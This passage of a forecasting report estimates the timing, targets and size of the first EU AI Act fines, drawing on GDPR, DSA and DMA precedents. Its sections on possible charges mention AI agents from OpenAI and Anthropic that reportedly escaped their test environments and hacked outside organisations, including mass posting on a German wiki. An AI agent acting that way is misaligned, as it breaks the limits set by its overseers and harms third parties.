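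The biggest targets under both laws are foreign, mostly American, but the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models cover far fewer organisations than the GDPR does. Almost every organisation in Europe uses personal data, so early GDPR fines could fall on a hospital, a café or a car owner. Few companies make general-purpose models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, count 24 that have signed the code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused. The Commission therefore has few companies to choose from, and the GDPR's rate of one fine for every few hundred complaints does not show how likely it is to fine one of them. National authorities have a much wider choice, since any employer or shop might use a banned system or fail to disclose a chatbot.

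### Who brings the case

Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so the one-stop shop cannot delay its cases. This probably saves less time than the one-stop shop's reputation for delay suggests, because most of the delay in the large Irish cases came during the investigation, and the AI Office still has to investigate.

The AI Act has no one-stop shop, so other regulators also cannot push a fine up the way the European Data Protection Board did in several Irish cases. The Act's closest equivalent to that board, the AI Board, only advises and coordinates, as Marcelin notes.

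The GDPR record is a closer match for enforcement by national authorities. Marcelin reports researchers' concern that national enforcement of the AI Act will be uneven. GDPR enforcement was uneven too, and Spain imposed about a third of the early fines that Hilliard found. A few authorities may apply both laws, as the Dutch authority has proposed to do.

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) predicted that national enforcement would be even more "lacklustre" than under the GDPR. EU law guarantees data protection authorities independence from governments, but the draft gave market surveillance authorities no such guarantee. The Commission expected each country to need only 1 to 25 extra full-time staff, although the larger data protection authorities already had hundreds. The final Act addresses the first criticism, at least on paper,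 by requiring national authorities to use their powers independently.

Siegmann and Anderljung were more hopeful about product inspectors. The draft clearly gave authorities the legal power to impose heavy penalties, but the pair were uncertain whether authorities would have the money and staff to find breaches. The Irish data protection authority's budget, for example, had grown to €23 million by 2022, yet a campaign group reported in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to it were unresolved. Product inspectors had a better record. Under similar safety standards, the EU had recalled ten times as many Chinese-made toys as the United States.

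That record may not carry over to AI. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that the draft expected inspectors to look for AI-generated content on social networks, judge manipulative design and examine the algorithms behind welfare payments, which is very different work from testing toys. Their argument is the stronger one for the next year or two, because the duties for high-risk systems, which most resemble product safety, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the prohibitions and disclosure rules already in force resemble it least. The Digital Omnibus has eased the problem by making the AI Office responsible for supervising many of the best-known chatbots.

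### Complaints and company reports

Nearly half of the early GDPR cases began with complaints, and a complainant can take an authority to court if it does not respond. The draft AI Act gave the people affected by AI systems no right to complain. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this a serious weakness because complaints had forced reluctant regulators to act against powerful technology companies. Their example was Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner whose complaint about Facebook led the Court of Justice to strike down an EU–US agreement on data transfers in 2015.

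The final Act added a right to complain in Article 85, but it does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act also gives people no right to sue a company for breaking it, though they can sue under other EU laws. Consumer organisations can also use the EU's rules on collective lawsuits, which Article 110 extends to the Act. A group like noyb could still choose a company, gather evidence and file a complaint on the first possible day, as it did in 2018, but it would have fewer ways than under the GDPR to make a slow authority finish the case.

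Companies' own reports were the other main source of GDPR cases, and the AI Act may be stronger here. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and notify the Commission when they expect a model in training to reach the systemic-risk threshold. Those that signed the code of practice also send it a safety framework and, around the time of release, a report on each model's tests and safeguards. Data protection authorities do not routinely receive such accounts of a company's risks. The Commission can compare these documents with what happened, much as it compared Temu's risk assessment with tests of products from its site.

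Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it can be hard to say which company must report an incident involving an AI agent, because the harm may come from a combination of the model, the tools it uses and the settings a customer chose. This problem largely doesn't arise in the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins because the companies were testing their own models.

### New law and late standards

Data protection authorities had applied a similar law for more than two decades when the GDPR took effect. AI regulators have no earlier AI law to rely on, and one result is the dispute over whether the research exemption covers the summer break-ins. A new law is more likely to delay the decision in a case than its start, because the regulator has to defend its reading of every clause. The Digital Services Act was also new, and the Commission opened proceedings against X four months after the Act's main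 duties applied.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observed that the AI Act's ban on manipulative AI closely resembles a 2005 consumer law against practices that distort people's buying decisions. They expected the ban to achieve little, because the draft required the seller to intend the distortion and few sellers would admit to that. The final version also covers unintended distortion, but an authority must still show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. An authority with good evidence of manipulation might find the consumer law easier to use, just as Italy used the GDPR against ChatGPT. The first penalty for manipulative AI could then come under consumer law instead of the AI Act.

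Technical standards matter more for the AI Act than they did for the GDPR. Gardhouse and colleagues expected the delayed standards for high-risk systems only in the last quarter of 2026, and these may still leave a lot open. The accuracy standard, for example, covers how to measure accuracy but sets no minimum level. Companies must also decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk, and experts could not firmly classify nearly 40% of the 106 uses of AI they examined. Early high-risk cases could therefore depend on whether the rules apply.

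The first Commission case does not have to wait for the delayed standards, because the code of practice for general-purpose models has existed since July 2025. Under the code, providers mostly choose "appropriate" measures and justify them, so the Commission will find it easier to prove that a company broke its own written promises than that it chose the wrong safeguards.

### US pressure and the 2026 delay

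The Commission enforces the AI Act against mostly American companies and also negotiates trade agreements. The US government can therefore threaten it in ways that have little force against the data protection authorities in Dublin and Paris, which do not negotiate trade agreements.

In July 2026 US lawmakers asked President Trump to open a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, a US law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the fines on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).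 In October Penfrat (2026) quoted a Politico report that the US would not lower its tariffs on EU steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act.

There is little sign so far that the pressure has stopped the Commission. Since Trump's announcement, it has sent its first AI Act requests, questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and issued preliminary findings against Meta under the Digital Services Act. It has not fined an American company under either platform law in the four and a half months since, but its last three rounds of such fines came more than seven months apart.

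Pressure might have less visible effects, such as proceedings that open later, a smaller fine or a settlement. The AI Act makes settling easy because the Commission can accept commitments from providers of the most capable models before it opens proceedings. Uuk also reports that the EU hopes for a global AI agreement after the US midterm elections, which may be a reason to avoid a quarrel.

Uuk reports, however, that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, and Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), relaying Politico, describes leaders as open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax. A case over the break-ins would also be harder to present as an attack on American business than one over an app store, because the complaint is that AI agents hacked other organisations. US pressure will probably affect the timing and form of the first Commission case more than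 whether the Commission brings one.

Companies also have influence. Gardhouse and colleagues relay concerns that leading American providers had privileged access while experts were drafting the code of practice. Oueslati, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote the article that raised the concerns, so their account does not independently confirm them.

The 2026 postponement is weak evidence that regulators will enforce the AI Act with restraint. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties, which may make national authorities wary of being strict while politicians are relaxing the law, but it also added two bans and gave the AI Office more power. Its clearest effect is to limit which early cases regulators can bring. All of the GDPR's duties applied from the same day, so its first two years show which breaches authorities chose to pursue when they could enforce the whole law, whereas AI regulators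 will at first be able to enforce only part of theirs.

### How much weight each record gets

The table shows how much each past record should count in forecasting the first Commission case and the first national case. The author set the weights by judgement, not from a study or formula. Each column adds up to 100%.

| Past record | First Commission case | First national case |
|---|---|---|
| Early GDPR fines, mostly against local organisations | 5% | 40% |
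| GDPR cases against technology companies outside the one-stop shop (Google in 2019, Clearview, OpenAI, Replika) | 20% | 15% |
| GDPR cases under the one-stop shop | 5% | 0% |
| Digital Services Act | 50% | 5% |
| Digital Markets Act | 15% | 0% |
| Product inspections | 5% | 30% |
| New York City's hiring law | 0% | 10% |

For the first Commission case, the Digital Services Act gets half the weight because it has the same enforcer, nearly the same steps, and risk assessment rules that resemble the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Some of its cases also went ahead despite US pressure. It has produced only three fines, so it does not get more weight. The Digital Markets Act has the same enforcer, but its rules are more specific, and the Commission already knew Apple's conduct from an earlier case.

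The GDPR cases outside the one-stop shop get 20% because in each, a single authority dealt directly with a foreign technology company, and two concerned chatbots. Cases under the one-stop shop involved similar companies but followed a procedure the AI Act lacks, so they are mainly useful for predicting what happens on appeal. Early local fines get 5% because they show that regulators start with what they can easily prove. Product inspections also get 5% because the AI Act borrows some of their powers, such as withdrawal from the market. New York's small city department is too unlike the Commission to count.

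This report gives early GDPR fines the most weight in predicting the first national case because the targets, the unevenness among authorities and the reliance on complaints are similar. Their weight is limited because complainants have weaker rights under the AI Act and the authorities have no earlier AI law to build on. Product inspections get the second most weight because AI Act inspectors work under the same general regulation, but few of the duties now in force involve a product that a laboratory can test.

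The 15% weight for GDPR cases outside the one-stop shop rests mostly on Clearview, because the AI Office would now handle a company like OpenAI. New York gets 10% because its record shows that a law on hidden algorithms may produce no visible case for years. The Digital Services Act gets 5% because the fine against X shows that regulators can prove misleading design and poor disclosure from outside a company. The Digital Markets Act gets no weight because national authorities do not enforce it, and GDPR one-stop-shop cases get none because the AI Act has no such system.

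The forecast for each question is the weighted average of the records' figures. If a record has no figure for a question, as with New York and the size of fines, the calculation omits that record and scales up the other weights in proportion. Modest disagreements about the weights have little effect on the forecast. If one record suggests a 10% chance that the first breach will be procedural and another suggests 60%, moving ten percentage points of weight from the first to the second raises the forecast by only five points.

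## Estimating when the first AI Act decisions will come

The European Commission will probably open its first formal AI Act case by the end of January 2027, but it is unlikely to fine an AI company before 2028. A national authority could fine a company sooner. These forecasts are based on how long regulators took to act under similar laws, adjusted by judgement where the AI Act differs.

### How long earlier regulators took

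The table shows the first case in each record. The months run from the date the duties or powers began, except in the Italian case, where they run from ChatGPT's launch. A dash means there is no clear date or no known decision.

| Record | First case | Months to opening | Months from opening to decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, local fines | Portuguese hospital | – | – | Under 2 |
| GDPR outside the one-stop shop | Google, France | 0 | 8 | 8 |
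| GDPR under the one-stop shop | Twitter, Ireland | 8 | 23 | 31 |
| GDPR and chatbots | OpenAI, Italy | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Digital Services Act (DSA), Commission | X | 4 | 24 | 27 |
| DSA, Dutch authority | Snapchat | 7 | – | – |
| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Apple and Meta | Under 1 | 13 | 13 |
| New York City's hiring law | None known after 29 months | – | – | – |

The regulators that acted opened their first case within eight months, and the case itself took most of the time before a decision. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had held its powers over AI models for four months, about as long as it took to open its case against X.

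Six of the Commission's DSA and DMA cases have ended in fines, after 13, 13, 19, 24, 28 and 28 months. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic opened in December 2026 or January 2027 and took 13 to 28 months, the fine would come between January 2028 and May 2029. At the median of about 22 months, it would come in October or November 2028. But the case may not open that soon, and it may not end in a fine.

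### Updating on the Bloomberg report

Bayes' rule shows how much to change a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the event were coming than if it were not.

Enforcement of the DSA gives a starting probability that a request for information will lead to proceedings. The European Commission's dated list of its actions under that law named 18 companies that had received a request by 24 July 2026. The Commission had opened proceedings against four of them (X, TikTok, Temu and AliExpress) within about four months of each company's first request, a total of eight within a year, and ten by July 2026.

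Four out of 18 is 22%, and the October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic will be about four months old at the end of January. The chance is a little higher for these two because the requests followed specific incidents and the AI Office had already judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The dispute over the research exemption lowers it. A starting probability of 25% (odds of 1 to 3) seems fair.

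The new evidence is Bloomberg's report of 4 December, relayed by Stanciuc, that proceedings could open that month or in January. If the Commission really was about to open a case, a major news organisation might well hear of it first. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported on the Commission's plans before the Commission opened a DSA case over X's chatbot Grok in January 2026, according to *Brussels Escalates Scrutiny on Generative AI Compliance* (2026). Suppose the chance of such a story is 60% if a case will open by the end of January, and 10% if it will not, since officials sometimes leak plans that are delayed or dropped.

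The story is then six times as likely if a case is coming as if one isn't. Multiplying odds of 1 to 3 by six gives 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. The Commission's comment that it was still assessing the replies hardly changes this, because a spokesperson would say the same whether or not a case was coming.

The 60% and 10% are guesses. The Grok example shows that stories sometimes precede real cases, but not how often such stories are wrong. The table shows the probability after the report for other starting probabilities and likelihood ratios.

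| Starting probability | Story 3 times as likely | Story 6 times as likely | Story 12 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 35% | 51% | 68% |
| 25% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 40% | 67% | 80% | 89% |

Most of these figures are above 50%, so the Commission will probably open a case by the end of January, though the exact probability is uncertain. The chance by the end of December is only about 30%, because Bloomberg's sources allowed for a delay. The Commission could still open a case just before the holidays, as it did with its first case against X on 18 December 2023 and one against TikTok on 17 December 2024.

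If January passes without a case, the Commission could still open one later in 2027. Under the DSA, four of the 14 companies that had not faced proceedings after about four months faced them within a year of the first request. The chance that at least one AI company will face proceedings is higher than four in 14, because more than 30 have received requests. If that chance is 60%, it adds 20 percentage points (60% of the remaining 33%), which brings the probability of a case by the end of 2027 to 87%.

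The Commission will soon have another law to use against OpenAI, which could reduce this figure. ChatGPT must meet the DSA's stricter duties by the end of December, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The Commission may prefer the DSA for complaints about what ChatGPT shows its users, as it did for Grok. The DSA would be less useful against the summer break-ins, which happened during tests and not on the public service.

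### From proceedings to a fine

For the Commission to fine an AI company by a given date, it must open proceedings, the proceedings must end in a fine, and the decision must come by that date. Multiplying the probabilities of these three steps gives the forecast, as long as each is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

#### Will the case end in a fine?

Four DSA cases have finished completely. Three (75%) ended in fines, and one, over TikTok Lite, ended in commitments. The Commission eventually fined all three companies that it investigated when the DMA took effect. The other records have no comparable figure, so the weights from the previous section are scaled up for these two, which gives a weighted average of (50 × 75% + 15 × 100%) ÷ 65, or 81%.

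This is probably too high. The Commission has also settled parts of cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Counting each settlement separately gives three fines and four settlements under the DSA, which lowers the weighted figure to 56%. *The Commission takes the lead*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, also concludes that companies that talk to the Commission early may avoid a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission documents before it formally asked for them.

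Cooperating with regulators does not guarantee that a company will avoid a fine, however. The Commission fined Google in July 2026 even as regulators praised its progress towards compliance, according to The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026).

A reasonable estimate, between the two weighted figures, is a 65% chance that the Commission fines at least one of the companies it proceeds against. Having two possible targets raises the chance only slightly, because OpenAI and Anthropic would both rely on the research exemption, and a legal interpretation that protected one would probably protect the other.

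#### Will the fine come in time?

A case that opens around 1 January 2027 would have 12 months until the end of 2027, 24 until the end of 2028 and 36 until the end of 2029. The table shows how many past cases that ended in a fine would have finished within each period. It leaves out Clearview, which has no clear opening date, as well as local GDPR fines and product inspections.

| Record | Weight | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Within 36 months |
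|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA: X, Temu, AliExpress | 50% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DMA: Apple, Meta, Google | 15% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GDPR outside the one-stop shop: Google, OpenAI, Replika | 20% | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GDPR under the one-stop shop: six large cases | 5% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Weighted average | | 7% | 64% | 97% |

These averages are too optimistic because they include only finished cases. Meta's two DSA cases from spring 2024 and part of TikTok's from February 2024 are still missing from the list of decisions more than two years later. The X case ended less than two weeks before the 24-month mark, so an equally long case opened in late January 2027 would miss the end of 2028. The AI Office is also small and would have to defend its reading of a new law. Lower figures of 5%, 55% and 85% allow for these factors.

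Long waits can also end suddenly. DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (26 November 2025) attributed the lack of any Commission sanctions under the DSA partly to the law's complexity. The Commission fined X nine days later.

#### The three estimates multiplied

If a case instead opened in mid-2027, the chance of a fine would be about 15% by the end of 2028, about 18 months later, and about 75% by the end of 2029, about 30 months later. Both estimates are again a little below the past record.

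| Fine by | Case opens by 31 January 2027 | Case opens later in 2027 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | 67% × 65% × 5% = 2% | Close to 0% | 2% |
| 31 December 2028 | 67% × 65% × 55% = 24% | 20% × 65% × 15% = 2% | 26% |
| 31 December 2029 | 67% × 65% × 85% = 37% | 20% × 65% × 75% = 10% | 47% |

A fine for refusing to answer could come faster, because the Commission would have little to prove beyond the missing reply. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied, so this route adds only about one percentage point to each total. Cases that open in 2028 add perhaps two more points to the last total. The forecasts are therefore 3%, 27% and 50%.

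Whether the Commission opens a case by the end of January will affect the estimate more than any of these adjustments. If it does, the chance of a fine by the end of 2028 rises from 27% to about 37%, and if it does not, the chance falls to about 7%.

Preliminary findings should come well before a fine. The DSA list and Loyens & Loeff's account together cover nine companies whose first proceedings opened at least a year before July 2026. Six of them received their first preliminary findings within a year. Four of those six were pornography sites, which the Commission investigated together and charged on the same day. Counting the four as one case lowers the rate to three out of six. Multiplying a 67% chance of an early opening by a 50% chance of findings within the following year gives a 33% chance of preliminary findings by the end of 2027.

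### The first national fine

No national fine under the AI Act is known, although Spain's agency has had the power to impose one since August 2025. A fine could have gone unnoticed, so the forecast here is for the first publicly reported one.

#### A formula for waiting times

The time spent waiting for a first event is evidence of how often such events occur. Sixteen months without a fine make an average rate of one a month unlikely, but they are fairly consistent with one every two years.

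Suppose fines arrive at random at an unknown average rate of λ a month. The chance of seeing none in 16 months is then e^(−16λ), which is close to 1 when the rate is low and close to 0 when it is high. Before looking at the evidence, one gives each possible rate a weight proportional to λ^(a−1), where a larger *a* means a stronger prior belief in high rates. Multiplying these weights by e^(−16λ) shifts belief towards the low rates. Averaging the chance of no fine in the next 12 months over the adjusted weights gives (16/28)^a, so:

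Chance of at least one fine in the next 12 months = 1 − (16/28)^a

The 16 is the number of months already waited, and 28 is that number plus the next 12. One can think of *a* as the average number of fines expected over the next 16 months. With *a* = 1, the formula gives a 43% chance of at least one fine in the next 12 months. With *a* = 0.5, it gives 24%. Statisticians often use either value when they know little in advance, and the data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

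The result also depends on when the wait began. Outside Spain, fines for prohibited practices were to start in August 2026 under the Commission's timetable, so the wait from then is only four months.

| Months waited | *a* = 0.25 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (since August 2025) | 13% | 24% | 43% |
| 10 (a compromise) | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 4 (since August 2026) | 29% | 50% | 75% |

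The figures in the last row are high because four months without a fine is little evidence against high rates. They do not mean that fines are about to begin.

#### Why late authorities raise the forecast

The formula assumes a constant rate, but many countries named their authorities late, so few could have fined anyone for much of the past 16 months. Counting months separately for each country, instead of calendar months, allows for this.

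If only Spain, Italy and Finland could have imposed fines so far, for about 16, 14 and 11 months respectively, then 41 country-months have passed without a fine. These three would add 36 more over the next 12 months. If another 15 countries became able to fine halfway through the year on average, they would add 90, bringing the total for the next 12 months to 126 and the overall total to 167. Replacing 16/28 with 41/167 in the formula gives 50% for *a* = 0.5 and 75% for *a* = 1.

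This version probably overstates the chance, because it treats every country as equally active. Spain was unusually active in early GDPR enforcement, so one month there may produce as many decisions as several months elsewhere. A newly named authority also needs time to hire staff and finish a case.

The Dutch consumer authority shows how slowly a new national enforcer can start. It became responsible for the DSA in February 2025 and opened its first formal investigation, into Snapchat, that September. In January 2026 it opened another, into the gaming platform Roblox, which it expected to take about 12 months. According to Loyens & Loeff, it had made no decision on a breach by summer 2026.

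#### Comparing the formula with past cases

The weights for national cases give a higher figure, a 68% chance of a fine within 16 months of August 2026, or by December 2027. Early GDPR authorities easily issued fines within 16 months, so they count as 100%. Two of the four GDPR cases against technology companies outside the one-stop shop led to a fine in that time, so they count as 50%. These were Google and Clearview, though Clearview qualifies only if the count starts from the press reports and includes the Swedish fine on the police. New York and the DSA count as 0%, and product inspections are left out because they have no usable figure. The weighted average is (40 × 100% + 15 × 50%) ÷ 70 = 68%.

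This figure relies too heavily on the GDPR's fast start. Unlike data protection authorities in 2018, national AI authorities have no earlier law to build on and can enforce only part of the AI Act. Based on the dates in Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, the duties for high-risk systems in listed fields will apply for only the last few days of the 12-month forecast period.

An estimate of 45% seems reasonable. It is close to the simple formula's result for *a* = 1, because the late start of many authorities and the shortage of duties to enforce roughly cancel each other out.

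### Public forecasts

In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put a 63% chance on the AI Act leading to enforcement action against a leading AI company in 2026 (*Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*). The market had few traders. It counted a formal investigation, a fine or a publicly announced request for information as enforcement, so the October requests probably settle the question as "yes". The 63% therefore cannot be compared with a 30% chance of formal proceedings by the end of the year, which is a much harder test.

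The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a closer comparison for a fine. When the Metaculus forecasting question *Will the EU impose a Digital Markets Act fine during Q4 2025?* (skmmcj, 2025) opened in October 2025, the Commission had imposed a DMA fine in one of the six full quarters since the duties began, a base rate of 17%. It imposed none in Q4. For the AI Act, the forecasts above spread 24 percentage points over the four quarters of 2028, or about 6% a quarter. This is lower because the Commission had already opened its DMA cases, whereas its first AI Act case may not open or may end without a fine.

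### Dated forecasts

The table gives the forecasts as of 6 December 2026. "Proceedings" includes AI Office investigations of AI systems as well as cases about models.

| Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Commission opens formal proceedings against a named company | 31 December 2026 | 30% |
| | 31 January 2027 | 67% |
| | 31 December 2027 | 87% |
| Commission issues preliminary findings | 31 December 2027 | 33% |
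| Commission fines an AI company | 31 December 2027 | 3% |
| | 31 December 2028 | 27% |
| | 31 December 2029 | 50% |
| A national authority imposes the first publicly reported national fine | 6 December 2027 | 45% |
| The first fine under the Act comes from a national authority and not the Commission | No deadline | 75% |

The last figure follows from the different speeds of the two tracks. National authorities will have little competition from the Commission for most of 2027, and from December 2027 they can also enforce the high-risk duties. The Commission would most likely come first by fining a single company in 2028 while national authorities settle their early cases with warnings and orders.

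## Estimating the violation, the target and the size of the fine

The Commission's first AI Act fine will probably go to OpenAI or Anthropic for assessing or controlling a risk badly, and will probably be under €100 million. The first national fine will probably be far smaller and go to a small firm that used AI in a way the Act bans. The probabilities below are the author's estimates, which start from the weights for past records in the earlier table and adjust for features of the AI Act that those records don't reflect.

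### The charges OpenAI and Anthropic could face

The Commission could charge either company with a substantive breach, a procedural one or both.

| Charge | Type | What helps the Commission | What helps the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor assessment of the risk that agents would escape | Substantive | Agents did escape and hacked outside organisations | The exemption for research |
| Poor security or monitoring | Substantive | Outsiders discovered OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | The exemption; the code of practice leaves providers to choose "appropriate" measures |
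| Late, missing or incomplete incident report | Procedural | The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident | The incident happened before the Commission could fine anyone |
| Incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission | Procedural | The research exemption does not matter | Both companies replied, and nobody has publicly accused them of misleading the Commission |

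The Commission has asked mostly about substance so far. According to Constantin, Henna Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that she said the same day that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents. After that statement, a case about late paperwork alone would be awkward for the Commission.

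The same facts can support both a substantive and a procedural charge. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on the German wiki over two months, and outside researchers discovered the posts, according to The Next Web. The Commission could treat this as a failure of monitoring, which is a substantive breach. OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident for weeks before the company disclosed it publicly. If the company was also late in reporting it to the Commission, that would be a procedural breach. The Commission published a template for incident reports in November 2025, so a company could hardly argue that it did not know what to include.

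### Do the Twitter and X cases favour a procedural charge?

Twitter's GDPR fine for reporting a data breach late is the closest precedent for a case about an incident report. OpenAI's silence about RubyGems looks similar, but the Commission would find a violation harder to prove than the Irish authority did. The GDPR normally requires a report within 72 hours, whereas the AI Act sets no fixed deadline for models, and the deadlines in the code of practice are voluntary. OpenAI could also argue that the incident was not serious enough to report.

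Nor would a procedural charge necessarily save much time. Twitter's case took 23 months, and the Commission's substantive case against X took 24.

In the X case, the Commission first finished the parts that outsiders could check, which suggests that it favours charges that are easy to prove, whatever their type. In the AI cases, the companies have disclosed the break-ins, but the Commission would still have to show that their risk assessments were poor, as it did with Temu.

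The Commission could also split an AI case, as it did with X. It might fine OpenAI for the missing report first and spend another year on the risk assessment part of the case. This is the most plausible route to a procedural first fine. If the Commission decides that the Act covers the incidents and imposes a fine, there is perhaps a 25% chance that the fine is only for failing to report or to answer questions.

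### How the research exemption changes the odds

Past cases suggest that the first fine will almost certainly be substantive. All the finished fines under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) were substantive, as were the GDPR fines against Google in 2019, Clearview, OpenAI and Replika. So were four of the six large one-stop-shop cases and 11 of the 15 early GDPR fines. Using the earlier weights and leaving out product inspections, which have no figure, the weighted average share of substantive fines is (50 × 100% + 15 × 100% + 20 × 100% + 5 × 67% + 5 × 73%) ÷ 95, or 97%.

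That is too high for the AI Act, because none of those regulators faced an exemption that might cover the whole incident. If OpenAI showed that the law did not apply to an unreleased model, it could defeat the charges about both risk and late reporting for that model. It would still have to answer the Commission truthfully, because it sells other models.

The table divides the possible outcomes by how the Commission reads the Act.

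| | The Act covers the incidents | The Act does not cover them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Commission takes this view | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of a fine if it does | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of both | 56% | 9% |
| Share of these fines that are mainly substantive | 75% | 0% |

The two chances of a fine add up to 65%, matching the earlier estimate of the chance that proceedings will end in a fine. Substantive fines make up 42 of those 65 percentage points (75% of 56), so about 65% of all fines against these two companies are substantive and the other 35% are procedural.

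If nobody disputed the exemption, the chance of a fine would be 80% and 75% of the fines would be substantive. The dispute lowers the chance of a fine by 15 percentage points and the substantive share by ten. The 70% is a judgement based on Virkkunen's statement and the Commission's broad reading of the Act so far. The Commission also decides first, and a court will consider its interpretation only if the company appeals.

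### The chance that the first fine goes to another company

OpenAI or Anthropic will probably be the first company the Commission fines (75%), because it has questioned them about specific incidents. OpenAI is more exposed because of the wiki and RubyGems incidents as well as the attack on Hugging Face. It has about a 60% chance of being among the first companies fined, and Anthropic has about a 40% chance. These figures include a 25% chance that the Commission fines both on the same day, as it did with Apple and Meta.

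The remaining 25% covers every other company. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen also sent a wave of requests about copyright in August. A missing summary of training data is probably the easiest breach in the Act to prove, because anyone can look for the summary. It is also easy to fix, and the Commission has little reason to spend two years on fining a company that publishes a summary soon after receiving its letter.

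Another candidate is a general image generator that makes nude pictures of real people, because the AI Office supervises companies that build such a system on their own model. But the Commission might use the DSA instead, as it did with X's chatbot Grok.

If the first fine goes to one of these other companies, there is perhaps a 55% chance that it is substantive, a 35% chance that it is for transparency and a 10% chance that it is procedural. Combined with the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, that gives 62% substantive (75% × 65% + 25% × 55%), 29% procedural and 9% transparency. These estimates are too rough to justify such precise figures, so the forecast is 60% substantive, 30% procedural and 10% transparency.

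### What national authorities are likely to pursue

Denmark has gone further than most countries and shows how national law can decide the subject of a first case. Its law on enforcing the AI Act covers only the prohibited practices, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that in August the country had no supervisor for the new labelling rules and nowhere for people to complain. Under the Danish law, an authority could not bring a case about a missing label, however obvious the breach.

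The main Danish enforcer is Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the agency for digital government. According to its guidance, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, it enforces the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, scraping facial images and reading emotions at work or in education. The data protection authority enforces the bans on predicting crime from people's profiles and on sorting people by sensitive traits such as race or religion.

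In September the agency finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including inspections of the telemarketing industry, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). An inspection counts as a first decision here only if the authority finds a breach. Telemarketing is a sensible place to look, because a company could use AI to put unfair pressure on customers or to judge its staff's mood from their voices.

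#### Emotion recognition at work

The ban on reading emotions applies when a system infers them from biometric data such as a voice or facial expression, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's one-page guide *Forbudt brug af AI*. A call centre that scores whether its workers sound cheerful would probably break the law. Tiredness and pain do not count as emotions, so a haulage firm that detects tired drivers would not break it.

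UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock*, an article on a trade website, criticizes suppliers for still selling emotion recognition tools for workplaces. It names the Irish Workplace Relations Commission and France's CNIL as the national enforcers.

Early GDPR cases suggest that software for monitoring workers is a likely subject of the first AI Act cases. Many GDPR cases began with complaints about cameras that people could see. Workers often know which software monitors them, and they may have a union to complain for them. Rejected job applicants in New York, by contrast, rarely knew that software had screened them.

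#### Nudification apps and facial images

The nudification ban is newer, but an inspector can check many apps in minutes. The ban's text, reproduced in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), requires the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". This is close to the GDPR's definition of consent, which data protection authorities have applied for years.

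Finding someone to fine may be harder. The Act does not cover private, non-professional users, so the target would usually be the app's maker, which may have no office in the EU. Clearview also benefited from having no EU office. Data protection authorities can still use the GDPR to fine companies that scrape faces, so a first AI Act fine for scraping is unlikely.

#### Missing labels and disclosures

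Anyone can notice when a shop's chatbot does not tell customers it is a machine or when a business publishes an unlabelled deepfake, so complaints and inspections will probably find many such faults. But product inspectors normally let a seller supply a missing document, and most firms could add a line of text the same day. Authorities will therefore probably send many letters about labels and impose few fines.

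#### Likelihood of each subject

The past records suggest that the first fine here will also be substantive. If we count product inspections as half substantive and half procedural, which is a guess, the weights give about 71% substantive. The forecast is slightly lower than that because missing disclosures are easy to see.

| Subject of the first national fine | Type | Probability |
|---|---|---|
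| Undisclosed chatbot or unlabelled AI content | Transparency | 25% |
| Emotion recognition at work or in education | Substantive | 20% |
| Other prohibited practices, such as manipulation | Substantive | 20% |
| Nudification or child sexual abuse material | Substantive | 15% |
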